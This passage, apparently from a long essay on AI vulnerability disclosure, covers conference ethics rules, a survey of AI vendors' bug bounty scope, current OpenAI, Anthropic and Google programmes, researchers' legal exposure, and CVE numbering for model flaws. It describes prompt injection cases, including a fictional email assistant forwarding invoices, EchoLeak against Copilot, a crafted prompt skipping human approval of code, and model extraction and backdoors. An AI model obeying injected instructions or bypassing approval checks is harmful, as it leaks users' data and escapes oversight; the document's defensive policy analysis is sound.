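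TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* describes LightShed, a later attack on such protections, which appeared at USENIX Security in 2025. The researchers hope to work with others on stronger protections and to support artists. That is a sensible aim, but if Hönig and colleagues are right, stronger protections will still leave old pictures exposed.

### What do conferences ask of authors?

Conferences decide which papers they publish, so they could settle some of these questions for everyone who submits. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences. In the table, "conditional" means a conference requires or encourages an item only in some cases, such as when a paper reports a new vulnerability.

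| Conference | Separate ethics section | Analysis of harms and benefits | Steps to reduce harm | Coordinated disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE EuroS&P | Not specified | Required | Not specified | Not specified |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
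| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| ACM AsiaCCS | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

USENIX Security has the most detailed rules. It requires authors to identify everyone the work might affect, weigh the harms and explain why they decided to go ahead. CCS did not mention disclosure in its 2024 call for papers, but now refers authors to USENIX's requirements when ethical questions arise. NDSS tells authors to anticipate and address the harm that the research and its publication might do. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give the subject only a sentence or two.

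Even the USENIX rules leave a large gap. Authors must list either the steps they have taken to reduce harm or the risks that remain. A team could therefore build a hacking agent, test it in a sealed laboratory, admit that criminals might use it and publish the whole program. If the agent found no new vulnerability, the team would have nothing to disclose. Happe and Cito expect authors to be able to satisfy most of the rules by describing possible harms without doing much to prevent them. They want conferences to ask directly about disclosure, including of the safeguards that authors bypassed, and about how defenders can protect themselves.

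Experience at NeurIPS supports their doubts, since most of the compulsory impact statements that Albert and colleagues read added little to the papers. Requiring these statements was evidently not enough to make most authors think about how people might misuse their code.

Happe and Cito also describe a conflict between releasing prototypes so that others can reproduce the results and restricting access to prevent harm. Guo and colleagues deal with this by putting an ethics section next to one on open science and giving reviewers an anonymous package to examine. A conference could go further and let a few reviewers run the dangerous material on secure computers, while readers get only the public part. This would catch more errors like those in DeepSec, but the reviewers would need time and equipment that volunteers often lack.

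All six conferences reserve the right to reject papers that break their ethics rules, but Happe and Cito do not report how often any of them has done so. They compared the 54 papers they studied with the 2026 rules and found that most would have fallen short. Only 37 per cent had a separate ethics section, and 7 per cent weighed harms against benefits and explained the decision to proceed. Most of these papers predate the rules, so the comparison shows how much authors would have to change, but not whether reviewers will enforce the rules. Reviewers can also have other priorities. Those who assessed the Cambridge team's *Trojan Source* held the publicity about its disclosure against it.

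## Which reports do AI companies accept?

A conference can tell authors to warn the vendor, but the vendor decides which reports to accept. Many companies publish their rules in a vulnerability disclosure programme, which sets out what researchers may test and where to send reports, or in a bug bounty, which also pays for valid reports. Both usually state which products and kinds of flaw are "in scope", meaning that the company will consider reports about them. AI companies disagree about whether weaknesses in a model should be in scope.

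### The policies of 264 vendors

For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods looked for the policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI. They chose the companies from lists by the market research firm Gartner, in nine categories that include model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. Using these lists excluded firms that merely advertise AI, but the results may not apply to small vendors that build on other companies' components. The team searched for each policy in a directory of security contact files, on three bounty platforms and through search engines, then checked the company's own website.

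They found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies, or 36 per cent. About 40 per cent paid bounties and 16 per cent ran an unpaid programme. Another 21 companies gave only an email address or similar contact. Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

The team sorted the text of all 168 documents under 15 headings, such as scope, rewards and legal terms. They then divided what the 48 companies had written about AI into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two people independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed well (a kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and one of them labelled the rest. The team also used archived versions of the policies to see how the wording had changed since 2018.

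Piao and colleagues divided the companies into three groups, one of which was 46 "proactive" companies whose policies explained what to do with an AI flaw. Nine of these 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged reports of AI flaws and often supplied examples, testing guides or separate severity ratings. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, added AI products or attacks to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, offered a form or an email address for reporting AI problems but no reward.

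The largest group, 115 companies, was "silent". A silent company may still accept a report. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, although its policy didn't mention AI. For 49 of the silent companies, the platform that hosted their policy had added AI categories to its report form, so a researcher could select "prompt injection" without knowing whether the company would consider the report.

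The label for the remaining 103 companies, "restrictive", is misleading. Ninety-six of them are the companies with no reporting channel of any kind, and a start-up that has never set up a security inbox hasn't taken a position on AI. Only seven companies explicitly refused AI reports, and one of those, the bank Nubank, called its refusal temporary. (The totals don't quite add up either. The 46 proactive companies and these seven make 53, but the paper counts only 48 policies that mention AI.)

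### What is in scope?

The policies contained 140 statements that put some kind of AI flaw in or out of scope. The table gives the counts for the kinds that matter most here. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
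| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small and come from companies that had already put something about AI in writing, but the pattern is fairly clear. Companies accept reports that somebody could reach data or take actions without permission, as they would for any other software. They also nearly always accept reports of model extraction, which threatens their own property. They are much less willing to accept reports that a model said something it shouldn't have.

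### Do the reasons for exclusion hold up?

Seven vendors excluded some reports because the model was behaving as expected. Skyscanner, a travel search company, calls certain issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". That is a fair reason to reject a report that a chatbot got a fact wrong, since all chatbot developers expect such errors. Piao and colleagues draw a comparison with spell-checkers, which nobody expects to stop correcting a letter because it is abusive. But the companies behind the leading chatbots train them to refuse dangerous requests and tell the public so, which makes a jailbreak a failure by that standard even if the company expected somebody to find one.

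The most common reason, given by eight vendors, was a lack of security impact. Google's policy says that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This explains why prompt injection, which normally harms the user, is accepted more often than jailbreaking in the table. However, a jailbreak may also harm someone outside the conversation, such as a person whom the user then defrauds. Vendors overlook this harm if they consider only their own systems and customers.

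A better test is what the attacker gains. Google (2023) excluded harmful uses of AI that other tools already make possible, such as getting an answer that is available online. OpenAI's bounty for safety problems (2026) similarly excludes jailbreaks that return information anyone could easily find with a search engine. Under these rules, companies can reject many trivial reports without denying that a serious jailbreak could do harm.

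Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with the AI Incident Database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents linked to companies in their sample, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The database relies heavily on press coverage, so it probably overrepresents newsworthy failures relative to quiet intrusions, but the gap is still large. The researchers recommend that vendors at least keep track of these reports, though they don't conclude that companies should pay for them.

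Five vendors excluded problems that they could not reproduce consistently. Engineers do need to trigger a failure before they can test a repair. OpenAI's safety bounty sets a figure for this, requiring hidden text that hijacks a user's agent to work at least 50 per cent of the time. But an attacker can keep trying, so a low success rate doesn't make an attack safe. If an attack works one time in ten and the attacker sends it to 50 people, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

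1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995.

The 50 per cent threshold is also hard to apply with only a few tests. If an attack works half the time and an engineer tries it ten times, there is about a 38 per cent chance that it will succeed fewer than five times and the engineer will wrongly conclude that it fails the threshold. OpenAI's announcement doesn't set a number of attempts. Microsoft's policy is similarly hard to apply to language models, because it describes an adversarial input as one that produces a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output", and their output is partly random.

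Only two vendors, one of them OpenAI, argued that they could not fix the problem directly. TechTarget quotes OpenAI's original bounty page, which excluded model safety issues because "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This is mostly true of jailbreaks, but it is a weaker reason for rejecting reports, because a company can often mitigate a problem it cannot fully fix, as OpenAI did after Dropbox's report. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* draw the opposite conclusion from nearly the same premise. They describe abuse risks as often inherent to a product's features, and for that reason call for protections that limit exploitation at scale.

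Cost is a stronger argument against paying for every jailbreak. Under its bounty rules, Anthropic pays once for vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause. If all jailbreaks have the same cause, a company with that rule would pay for only one. But if each new wording counts separately, anyone with a program that generates jailbreaks could keep collecting bounties. Neither outcome is sensible, which may be why the companies that pay for jailbreaks do so only for a few especially serious kinds.

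### Do AI flaws need rules of their own?

Piao and colleagues offer two readings of the policies. In the first, AI flaws already fit rules based on harm to data and access. On this reading, an instruction that leaks customers' records is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model, and the company should pay for the report either way. Of 32 policy statements that described a flaw by its harm to the system, 29 put it in scope. Published rewards also support this reading. Of 33 bounties that listed rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most other flaws of similar severity and four paid less, but none paid more than its top reward for ordinary software.

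The researchers also report that 82 per cent of vendors had no rules specific to AI. This is weak evidence that these vendors think existing rules suffice, since many had no rules at all and others may never have considered the question.

On the other reading, AI flaws need their own rules because companies have to handle them differently. A data scientist might have to retrain a flawed model, with uncertain results, whereas a programmer can patch a database. Some companies already send AI reports to a separate address, and Piao and colleagues suggest finding out which department reads them. It also seems significant that Google and Microsoft, which process more reports than almost anyone, both wrote separate guidance for AI. Microsoft changed its AI rules more often than any other company in the sample, mostly to adjust its rewards and the way it judges reports.

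Existing rules for judging security reports work well for attacks on systems but badly for attacks on models. If hidden text makes an assistant forward somebody's email, the rules already cover that theft. They offer little help with a jailbreak that only produces text, because an engineer can't use them to compare a rude poem with instructions for making a pathogen.

### How far policy lagged behind research

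Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but Google and Microsoft were the first companies in the sample to declare such attacks in scope, in 2023. The delay is surprising because these attacks threaten the vendors' own property. The earliest mention of AI in any of the policies was an exclusion in Tripadvisor's policy in December 2018.

The delay was much shorter for attacks on chatbots. Jailbreaks and prompt injection became widely known after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Seven companies changed what their policies said about AI in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in 2025 by August. Piao and colleagues report that Asana, which makes project management software, invited reports of prompt injection in 2020, but that date looks doubtful. They give the month as March in one passage and June in another, and both are more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

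These dates show when a company first wrote about a kind of attack, but it might have accepted a report of one earlier. A researcher who copied a commercial model in 2019 might well have found a company willing to consider her report under its general rules, though she could not have known that before writing to it.

### The main programmes in late 2026

OpenAI has started paying for some AI flaws since the survey. Its security bounty covers flaws in products such as ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that critical flaws normally earn up to $30,000, while exceptional ones can earn $100,000 before bonuses.

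OpenAI's safety bounty opened in March 2026 for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities, such as agents that follow a stranger's instructions. Jailbreaks are out of scope. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward is $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible problems reported with a clear set of recommended remedies. Recommending remedies is hard for outsiders, who can't see how the product works inside. OpenAI may also pay for other flaws that could harm users, but only if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This requirement is a milder form of its original objection to model safety reports.

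OpenAI pays for jailbreaks in private. In July 2026 it made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. A jailbreak is universal if it gets the model to answer all of the bounty's biosafety questions. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic pays for jailbreaks on similar terms. In August 2024, it announced a bounty of up to $15,000 for invited researchers who found new universal jailbreaks in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. At the time, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). A second round, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, raised the maximum to $25,000 and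 tested safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released.

Anthropic's public bounty covers only its infrastructure and code. Under the rules of May 2026, jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, and Anthropic asks researchers to report them by email instead. Its page on voluntary commitments gives a different address for the same purpose. Both addresses may work, but a researcher could reasonably wonder which one Anthropic monitors.

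Google moved AI flaws into a separate reward programme in October 2025. It pays the most for attacks that make an AI product change a victim's account or data, up to $20,000 before bonuses and $30,000 with them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Reports of model theft earn at most $5,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. Complaints about a model's content go through another channel.

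| Programme | Main subject | Highest reward | Open to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Flaws in its products | $172,000 with bonuses | Public |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents and other abuse | $7,500 | Public |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants |
| Anthropic's second jailbreak round | Universal jailbreaks | $25,000 | Invited researchers |
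| Google AI programme | Harmful actions and data theft through AI products | $30,000 with bonuses | Public |

AI flaws still account for a small part of what companies pay for vulnerability reports. Google had paid just over $430,000 for AI-related reports by October 2025, according to its *How we're securing the AI frontier*. It paid more than $17 million across all its programmes in 2025 alone, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. This could mean that researchers find few AI flaws that qualify, or that Google's rules exclude most of what they find.

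A large reward may matter less to academics than permission to publish. Anthropic supports researchers' right to disclose, but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until it confirms in writing that they may, and it sets no deadline for that confirmation. This is awkward because Anthropic sets fixed deadlines for other vendors. OpenAI's original bounty had a similar condition, although the company typically gave permission within 90 days, according to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*. Anthropic does let researchers report similar flaws to other companies, which is useful when one attack works on several models.

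Companies are more willing to promise a quick reply than a quick fix. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and then to make its "best efforts" to complete the investigation promptly. In the survey, 65 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI committed the vendor to some timetable for responding, compared with 31 per cent of the policies that did not mention AI.

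Even these promises may be hard to keep, because language models have made it easy to write a plausible report of a flaw that doesn't exist. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one. By October, Google had temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) links the pause to a large number of poor AI-generated reports. Anthropic requires a working demonstration with every submission to its public bounty and may close false reports produced by a scanner or a language model. Such rules are reasonable, but a demonstration is harder to provide for an attack that works only some of the time. Private schemes also favour researchers the company already knows.

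### The legal position of outside researchers

A researcher who attacks a company's model without permission could lose her account, be sued or, at worst, be prosecuted. Losing the account is the most immediate worry, because terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, and the company can enforce those terms without going to court. If the company closes her account halfway through an experiment, she may be unable to finish.

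Breaking the terms is usually a matter of contract, but computer-misuse law can make some research a crime. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has, and it lets victims sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not merely when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. Someone who logs into her own account and persuades a chatbot to answer a forbidden question has therefore probably not broken this law, though the court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits. A researcher who uses prompt injection to open another customer's files would have a much weaker defence.

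In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. It does not bind state prosecutors or foreign governments, or stop a company from suing.

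It is also unclear how much research on models counts as looking for a "security flaw". Testing whether a chatbot gives racist answers may not count. A researcher will also find it harder to argue that a jailbreak is a security flaw if the company has stated in its published policy that it isn't one.

Many companies try to reassure researchers with a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against those who follow the rules. In the survey by Piao and colleagues, 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI contained such a clause, compared with 18 per cent of the others. Since many had no policy, at most about a fifth of the 264 companies made this promise.

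Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research that follows its policy, but it alone decides whether a researcher has acted in good faith. The policy also requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws, so the promise is least certain where the law is unclear, which is where they need it most. It is also unclear whether the promise protects people who look for jailbreaks, because the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope but invites people to report them. HackerOne, which hosts the programme, has a field in its records for a separate AI safe harbour, but Anthropic's was blank in May 2026.

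Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that AI companies commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They argued that companies' own access programmes are a poor substitute, because a company that chooses its researchers may favour those who are unlikely to embarrass it.

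Criminals can pretend to be researchers, as the group that misused Claude Code in 2025 did. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let independent bodies such as universities vet researchers in advance, and give suspended users a fair way to appeal. Vetting would keep out most impostors, but it could also exclude capable people who have no institution to vouch for them. Anthropic's current clause roughly matches the legal half of the proposal, at least for research within its scope, but it contains no commitment about accounts.

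## Can a weakness in a model have a CVE identifier?

A company that accepts a report about its AI product still has to decide whether the flaw should get a public number, called a CVE identifier. If it doesn't get one, the people who need to deal with the flaw may never hear of it. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database lists only flaws that have a CVE identifier. When federal security rules tell agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take that to mean the ones in the database. Many commercial scanners also rely on the identifiers, working out which version of a program a server is running and then looking up the identifiers for that version.

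The paper is a thought experiment by four researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. They asked what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE identifiers, and followed an imaginary case through six stages: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. They went through the stages once for a learning algorithm and once for a trained model. They excluded ordinary bugs in machine learning software, such as buffer overflows in TensorFlow.

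### Numbering an algorithm

CERT/CC's warning about gradient descent, VU#425163, was the test case for algorithms. Three of the four researchers had helped to write it. The note has a CERT/CC number but no CVE identifier.

If weaknesses in models could have CVE identifiers, the way people discover them would hardly change, although more than 1,900 papers on attacking models would count as vulnerability research. Deciding how many identifiers to issue would be harder. The CVE Program gives separate identifiers to flaws that can be fixed independently. Every model trained with a weak algorithm inherits the weakness, and nobody can fully repair one of those models without a better algorithm. They would therefore all share one identifier, even if one model sorts photographs and another steers a car.

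At intake, analysts usually give a flaw a severity score under CVSS, based on the "reasonable worst case". That is hard to define for an algorithm that people use for almost everything. Spring and colleagues assumed that an attacker could reach the model over a network, with little difficulty, without an account and without any action by a user. They also assumed that fooling a model could affect the larger system around it, for example by making a car crash, with high damage to integrity and availability. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, those answers give 5.76 for impact and 3.89 for ease of exploitation, and the score is

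min(1.08 × (5.76 + 3.89), 10) = 10.0.

The researchers thought this maximum score was probably unreasonable and suspected that CVSS was the problem, since people also complain that it works badly for medical devices and industrial equipment.

During analysis, a security team must find out whether it owns anything with the flaw. Companies already struggle to track which software libraries their products contain, and few list the learning algorithms. Vendors might also treat the algorithms as trade secrets and refuse to reveal them. The team then needs a way to reduce the risk. Administrators who cannot patch a file-sharing service can at least keep it off the public internet, but Spring and colleagues knew of no public discussion of how to similarly isolate a learning algorithm from hostile inputs.

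Coordination would be difficult with no owner to contact and no list of affected products. The attack had also been public for years, so researchers would wonder why it was getting a CVE identifier now. The disclosure customs of machine learning and security would also conflict. Spring and colleagues describe machine learning researchers as working with "zero notification", meaning they publish without warning anybody. A researcher could post an attack, and by the next morning security teams would have a flaw with a CVE identifier but no patch.

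At the response stage, owners would have no simple scan to find affected systems and no complete fix to install. They could restrict what a system is allowed to do, or decide that it was no longer worth the risk. Many organisations also require staff to promptly fix every flaw that has a CVE identifier, so an identifier for gradient descent would put them in breach of policy indefinitely.

### The MD5 precedent and CWE-1039

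The CVE Program has assigned an identifier to a flaw in an algorithm before. CVE-2004-2761 covers a weakness in MD5, a method of computing a short fingerprint for a file so that a recipient can check that nobody has altered it. Researchers found ways to make two different files with the same fingerprint, which lets an attacker substitute one for the other.

The MD5 precedent shows that a flaw doesn't have to be in one company's code to get a CVE identifier. But MD5 has a published standard and a standards body responsible for it, the Internet Engineering Task Force, while gradient descent has no comparable owner. Programmers could also replace MD5 with a better fingerprint, whereas Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent.

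They nevertheless concluded that the CVE rules of the time favoured giving VU#425163 an identifier. Those rules called for a single identifier when a flaw lay in a specification that nobody could use securely. Several of the researchers and their colleagues at CERT/CC still disliked the idea. They pointed out that the flaw had no owner and that some models never receive input from an attacker. They preferred to list the problem as a type of weakness in the Common Weakness Enumeration.

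The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) already had an entry for this weakness, CWE-1039, which covers automated recognition that fails to detect or handle adversarial changes to its input. A gradient-trained image classifier can be an example of CWE-1039, just as Larchmere Scan was an example of a buffer overflow. Such an entry warns developers about a general problem without obliging anyone to patch it. The paper made no recommendation for or against a CVE identifier.

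### Numbering a trained model

A trained model looks more like an ordinary product, because it is a file that somebody publishes, often with a version, and that people may use for years. Spring and colleagues also found a possible precedent in CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple gave no further details, so they used an imaginary entry, "CVE-tee", as their example instead. It concerns a printed T-shirt that stopped two published models from detecting the person wearing it.

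When a weakness is discovered, it is hard to decide which models deserve a CVE identifier, because some exist for only a few hours during development. Spring and colleagues also knew of no defence that would stop an attacker who understood it, so every released model would have at least one open CVE entry.

The CVE programme would have more reports to handle, because one algorithm can produce a great many models. The paper is slightly inconsistent about how many more. It first predicts several orders of magnitude more identifiers than for algorithms, but concludes that there would be no more than several hundred a year, when the whole programme issued about 20,000. Most would probably score above 9 out of 10 for severity, because analysts considering the worst case can usually imagine a dangerous use for a model.

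Analysis and response would go better than they did for the gradient descent algorithm, because the threat is specific enough to allow more precise advice. Someone who knows about the T-shirt can require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, which a printed pattern is much less likely to fool.

Coordination would still be hard, because the publishers of free models do not know who uses their models in products. Researchers might also see an identifier as a black mark and stop sharing their models. Disclosure would still conflict with the pressure on academics to publish quickly.

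Spring and colleagues wrote this in 2020, when the typical target was an image classifier. Their points about severity and missing fixes apply to language models too. But ownership is often clearer now, because identifiable companies run the leading chatbots.

### What the current rules allow

The CVE Program has since rewritten its rules, and We Speak CVE describes assignment under the 2024 version as technology neutral. Under that version, numbering authorities (CNAs) could not decide a case solely because the product involved AI. They were also to assign identifiers whether or not a fix existed, which removes one of the analysts' objections to numbering VU#425163. If a CNA still could not decide after an honest effort, it was supposed to assign a number so that people could at least discuss the problem. The 2024 rules give MD5 as an example of how something can become a vulnerability when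 computers get faster.

Even so, not every weakness in a model qualifies. The version in force since 25 August 2026 advises CNAs to reject behaviour with no security impact. The CVE Program has also reworded its advice on detection to say that CNAs should not normally count a bypass of "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. They can make an exception if, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific flaw.

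This rule covers antivirus software, and I think it also covers most jailbreaks, because chatbots' safeguards are widely known to be imperfect. A CNA could therefore decline to give a jailbreak a CVE identifier without treating AI differently from other products. The 2024 wording gave a different example of an exception, a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so. That example would have helped a researcher who broke a safeguard the vendor had advertised. A researcher making the case now might have to argue that the safeguard is fundamentally ineffective, which one successful jailbreak does not show.

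A deliberate backdoor is more likely to qualify. The current rules let CNAs count a product as vulnerable if somebody has modified it to make it malicious, and a model with a hidden trigger fits that description well.

CNAs still have a lot of discretion. OpenAI (2025) became one for its own products, and its policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and similar behaviour. It will generally assign identifiers to flaws in software that it distributes, but not to those that exist only on its servers. The CVE Program accepts records for online services, and in 2024 it required a special tag for products that exist only as online services. OpenAI may leave out flaws on its servers because customers have nothing to install, but customers might still want to know that someone could have read their data.

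### Should the number go to the application or the model?

The CVE Program set up a working group on AI to settle such questions. *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, dates the group to August 2024. By January 2025 the group was drafting a document for the CVE Board, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). It also surveyed its members for their opinions and for specific cases in which they would assign an identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) describe the results as "surprisingly mixed" but give no figures, so we don't know which cases divided the members.

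By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. It covered prompt injection and bugs in loading model files. The group told the Board that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves (CVE Program minutes of 1 October). The Board discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. The programme does not seem to have published it since, at least not prominently, so CNAs have had to apply the general rules on their own.

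*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, by NVIDIA, is the fullest argument against giving CVE identifiers to weaknesses in models. NVIDIA sorts the weaknesses proposed for identifiers into flaws in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, and statistical behaviour that all models share. It would give identifiers to the software flaws. It thinks companies should handle tampering mainly by checking where their models and data come from, and should deal with statistical behaviour in the design of the application.

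NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed on the commands. NVIDIA argues that when someone copies a model by querying it repeatedly, the model is also working as designed, and the application should have limited the queries or given less detailed answers. In NVIDIA's view, an identifier for the model would only record that models are open to a known kind of attack, without helping anyone to fix it.

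The comparison with SQL injection is only partly convincing. Web developers can prevent SQL injection almost completely by sending the user's text to the database separately from the command. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from the material they are reading, so an application developer can limit the damage from prompt injection but cannot make the model immune to it. Also, a jailbroken model is not working as designed.

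NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in keeping identifiers off them, since they would give it more flaws to answer for. But it also makes software for running models, which could still receive identifiers under its proposal. NVIDIA's strongest argument holds regardless of who makes it. An identifier is useful when it helps a customer distinguish a product that has a problem from another product, or a later version, that doesn't. An identifier for the general fact that models can be jailbroken wouldn't help a customer do that.

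NVIDIA accepts one possible exception, a model in which someone has planted a backdoor. The file then has a defect that other models lack, and anyone who has downloaded it needs to know and can delete it.

The case for giving models CVE identifiers is strongest for downloadable models. If a thousand companies build products on the same published model, one identifier could warn them all at once, whereas separate identifiers for each application would arrive one by one, if at all. Zafran argues that without identifiers for models, fixes take longer after a weakness is discovered. Zafran sells security products, as does Palo Alto Networks, which argues in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* that AI vulnerability standards should also be part of the CVE Program. Spring and colleagues had a more modest hope, that shared identifiers would get machine learning researchers and security staff talking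 to each other.

NVIDIA's exception is probably too narrow, because an accidental defect can be just as specific to one model as a deliberate one. Suppose a developer releases a new version of a model that has lost most of its resistance to hidden instructions because of a mistake in training. Users of the old version would be safer not upgrading, and an identifier would be a way to warn them. For ordinary jailbreaks and adversarial examples, though, a CWE entry seems a better fit.

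### One email, three possible entries

Suppose that Larchmere, the fictional company from the first section, sells an email program called Larchmere Mail 2.0, which includes an assistant that runs on another company's language model. A stranger sends a customer a message containing a hidden instruction to forward recent invoices to an outside address. When the customer asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant reads the instruction and forwards the invoices.

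| Level | What the entry would describe | Who could act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application (CVE) | Larchmere Mail 2.0 sends messages on a stranger's instructions without asking | Larchmere | Require confirmation, and release version 2.1 |
| Model (CVE, disputed) | The model follows instructions in text that it was only supposed to summarise | The model's developer | Train it to resist better, without a guarantee |
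| Weakness class (CWE) | Products fail to keep outside text apart from the developer's instructions | Everyone who builds such products | Design against the problem and test for it |

The application clearly qualifies. An outsider obtained private data, the product has a name and a version, and Larchmere can fix the flaw without changing the model. The current rules also advise CNAs to treat default settings as vulnerabilities if they allow direct exploitation, and Larchmere chose to let the assistant send mail without asking.

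The entry for the model is harder to justify, because much of the security impact comes from Larchmere's design. The 2024 rules required a separate identifier for each vulnerable product if the shared component could be used safely, and a single identifier for the component if it could not. Here the model can be used safely, or at least much more safely, because Larchmere can make the assistant ask before it acts. Under those rules, a competitor's product that made the same mistake with the same model would therefore get its own identifier. The argument for giving the model an identifier would be stronger if an application had to act on strangers' messages without supervision, because it might have no such option.

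The weakness class CWE-1427 has existed since 2024. It covers products that build prompts in such a way that the model cannot distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. CIRCL's history of the entry includes proposals on prompt injection from as early as March 2023. CWE-1426, a related entry on checking a generative model's output, appeared one release earlier, according to PointGuard AI's *MITRE Adds AI-Related Weaknesses to the CWE Framework*.

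CNAs already assign CVE identifiers to cases like Larchmere's. CVE-2024-3303 describes a flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, that could let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue (an entry in a project's task list). The record lists the affected versions, and customers could fix the flaw by updating, for example to 17.6.5. In August 2026 a similar record appeared for Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a package for building agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the step where a person approves code before it runs. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* reproduces the record, including its instruction to upgrade to version 0.8.5. Both records list the flaw under an application rather than a model.

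### EchoLeak and the copied spam filter

The best-known real case resembles Larchmere's. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security described an attack they called EchoLeak, in which a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data it could access, without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft gave it the identifier CVE-2025-32711, rated it critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

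Microsoft assigned the identifier to Copilot rather than to the language model inside it, as the table would suggest. The attack had to get past several protections in Copilot, including a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on outside links and images. Microsoft could strengthen these protections without retraining a model. The case also shows that an identifier can be useful when customers have no patch to apply, because customers can learn from it that their data may have been exposed. Under OpenAI's policy, a comparable flaw on its servers would generally not receive an identifier.

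An older case is harder to classify. CVE-2019-20634 concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, a filter for unwanted and malicious mail that wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it checked. Researchers could collect enough of these scores to train a copy of the classifier, then study the copy to learn how to write emails that the real filter would rate as harmless.

This was model extraction followed by evasion, two standard attacks on models, and it got a CVE identifier years before the working group existed. But the record names a product, and Proofpoint could reduce the problem by withholding the scores. NVIDIA's analysis would also put the fault in the application, because the output was too detailed. The case is therefore a poor precedent for assigning CVE identifiers to models themselves.

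A CNA might not make the same decision today. If it saw the main harm as getting bad emails past a spam filter, the new advice on imperfect detection would count against an identifier. If it focused on the leaked scores, it could call the leak a specific flaw in the implementation. Both descriptions are accurate, so the outcome would depend on how the researcher wrote the report.

### Scores, silent updates and copies

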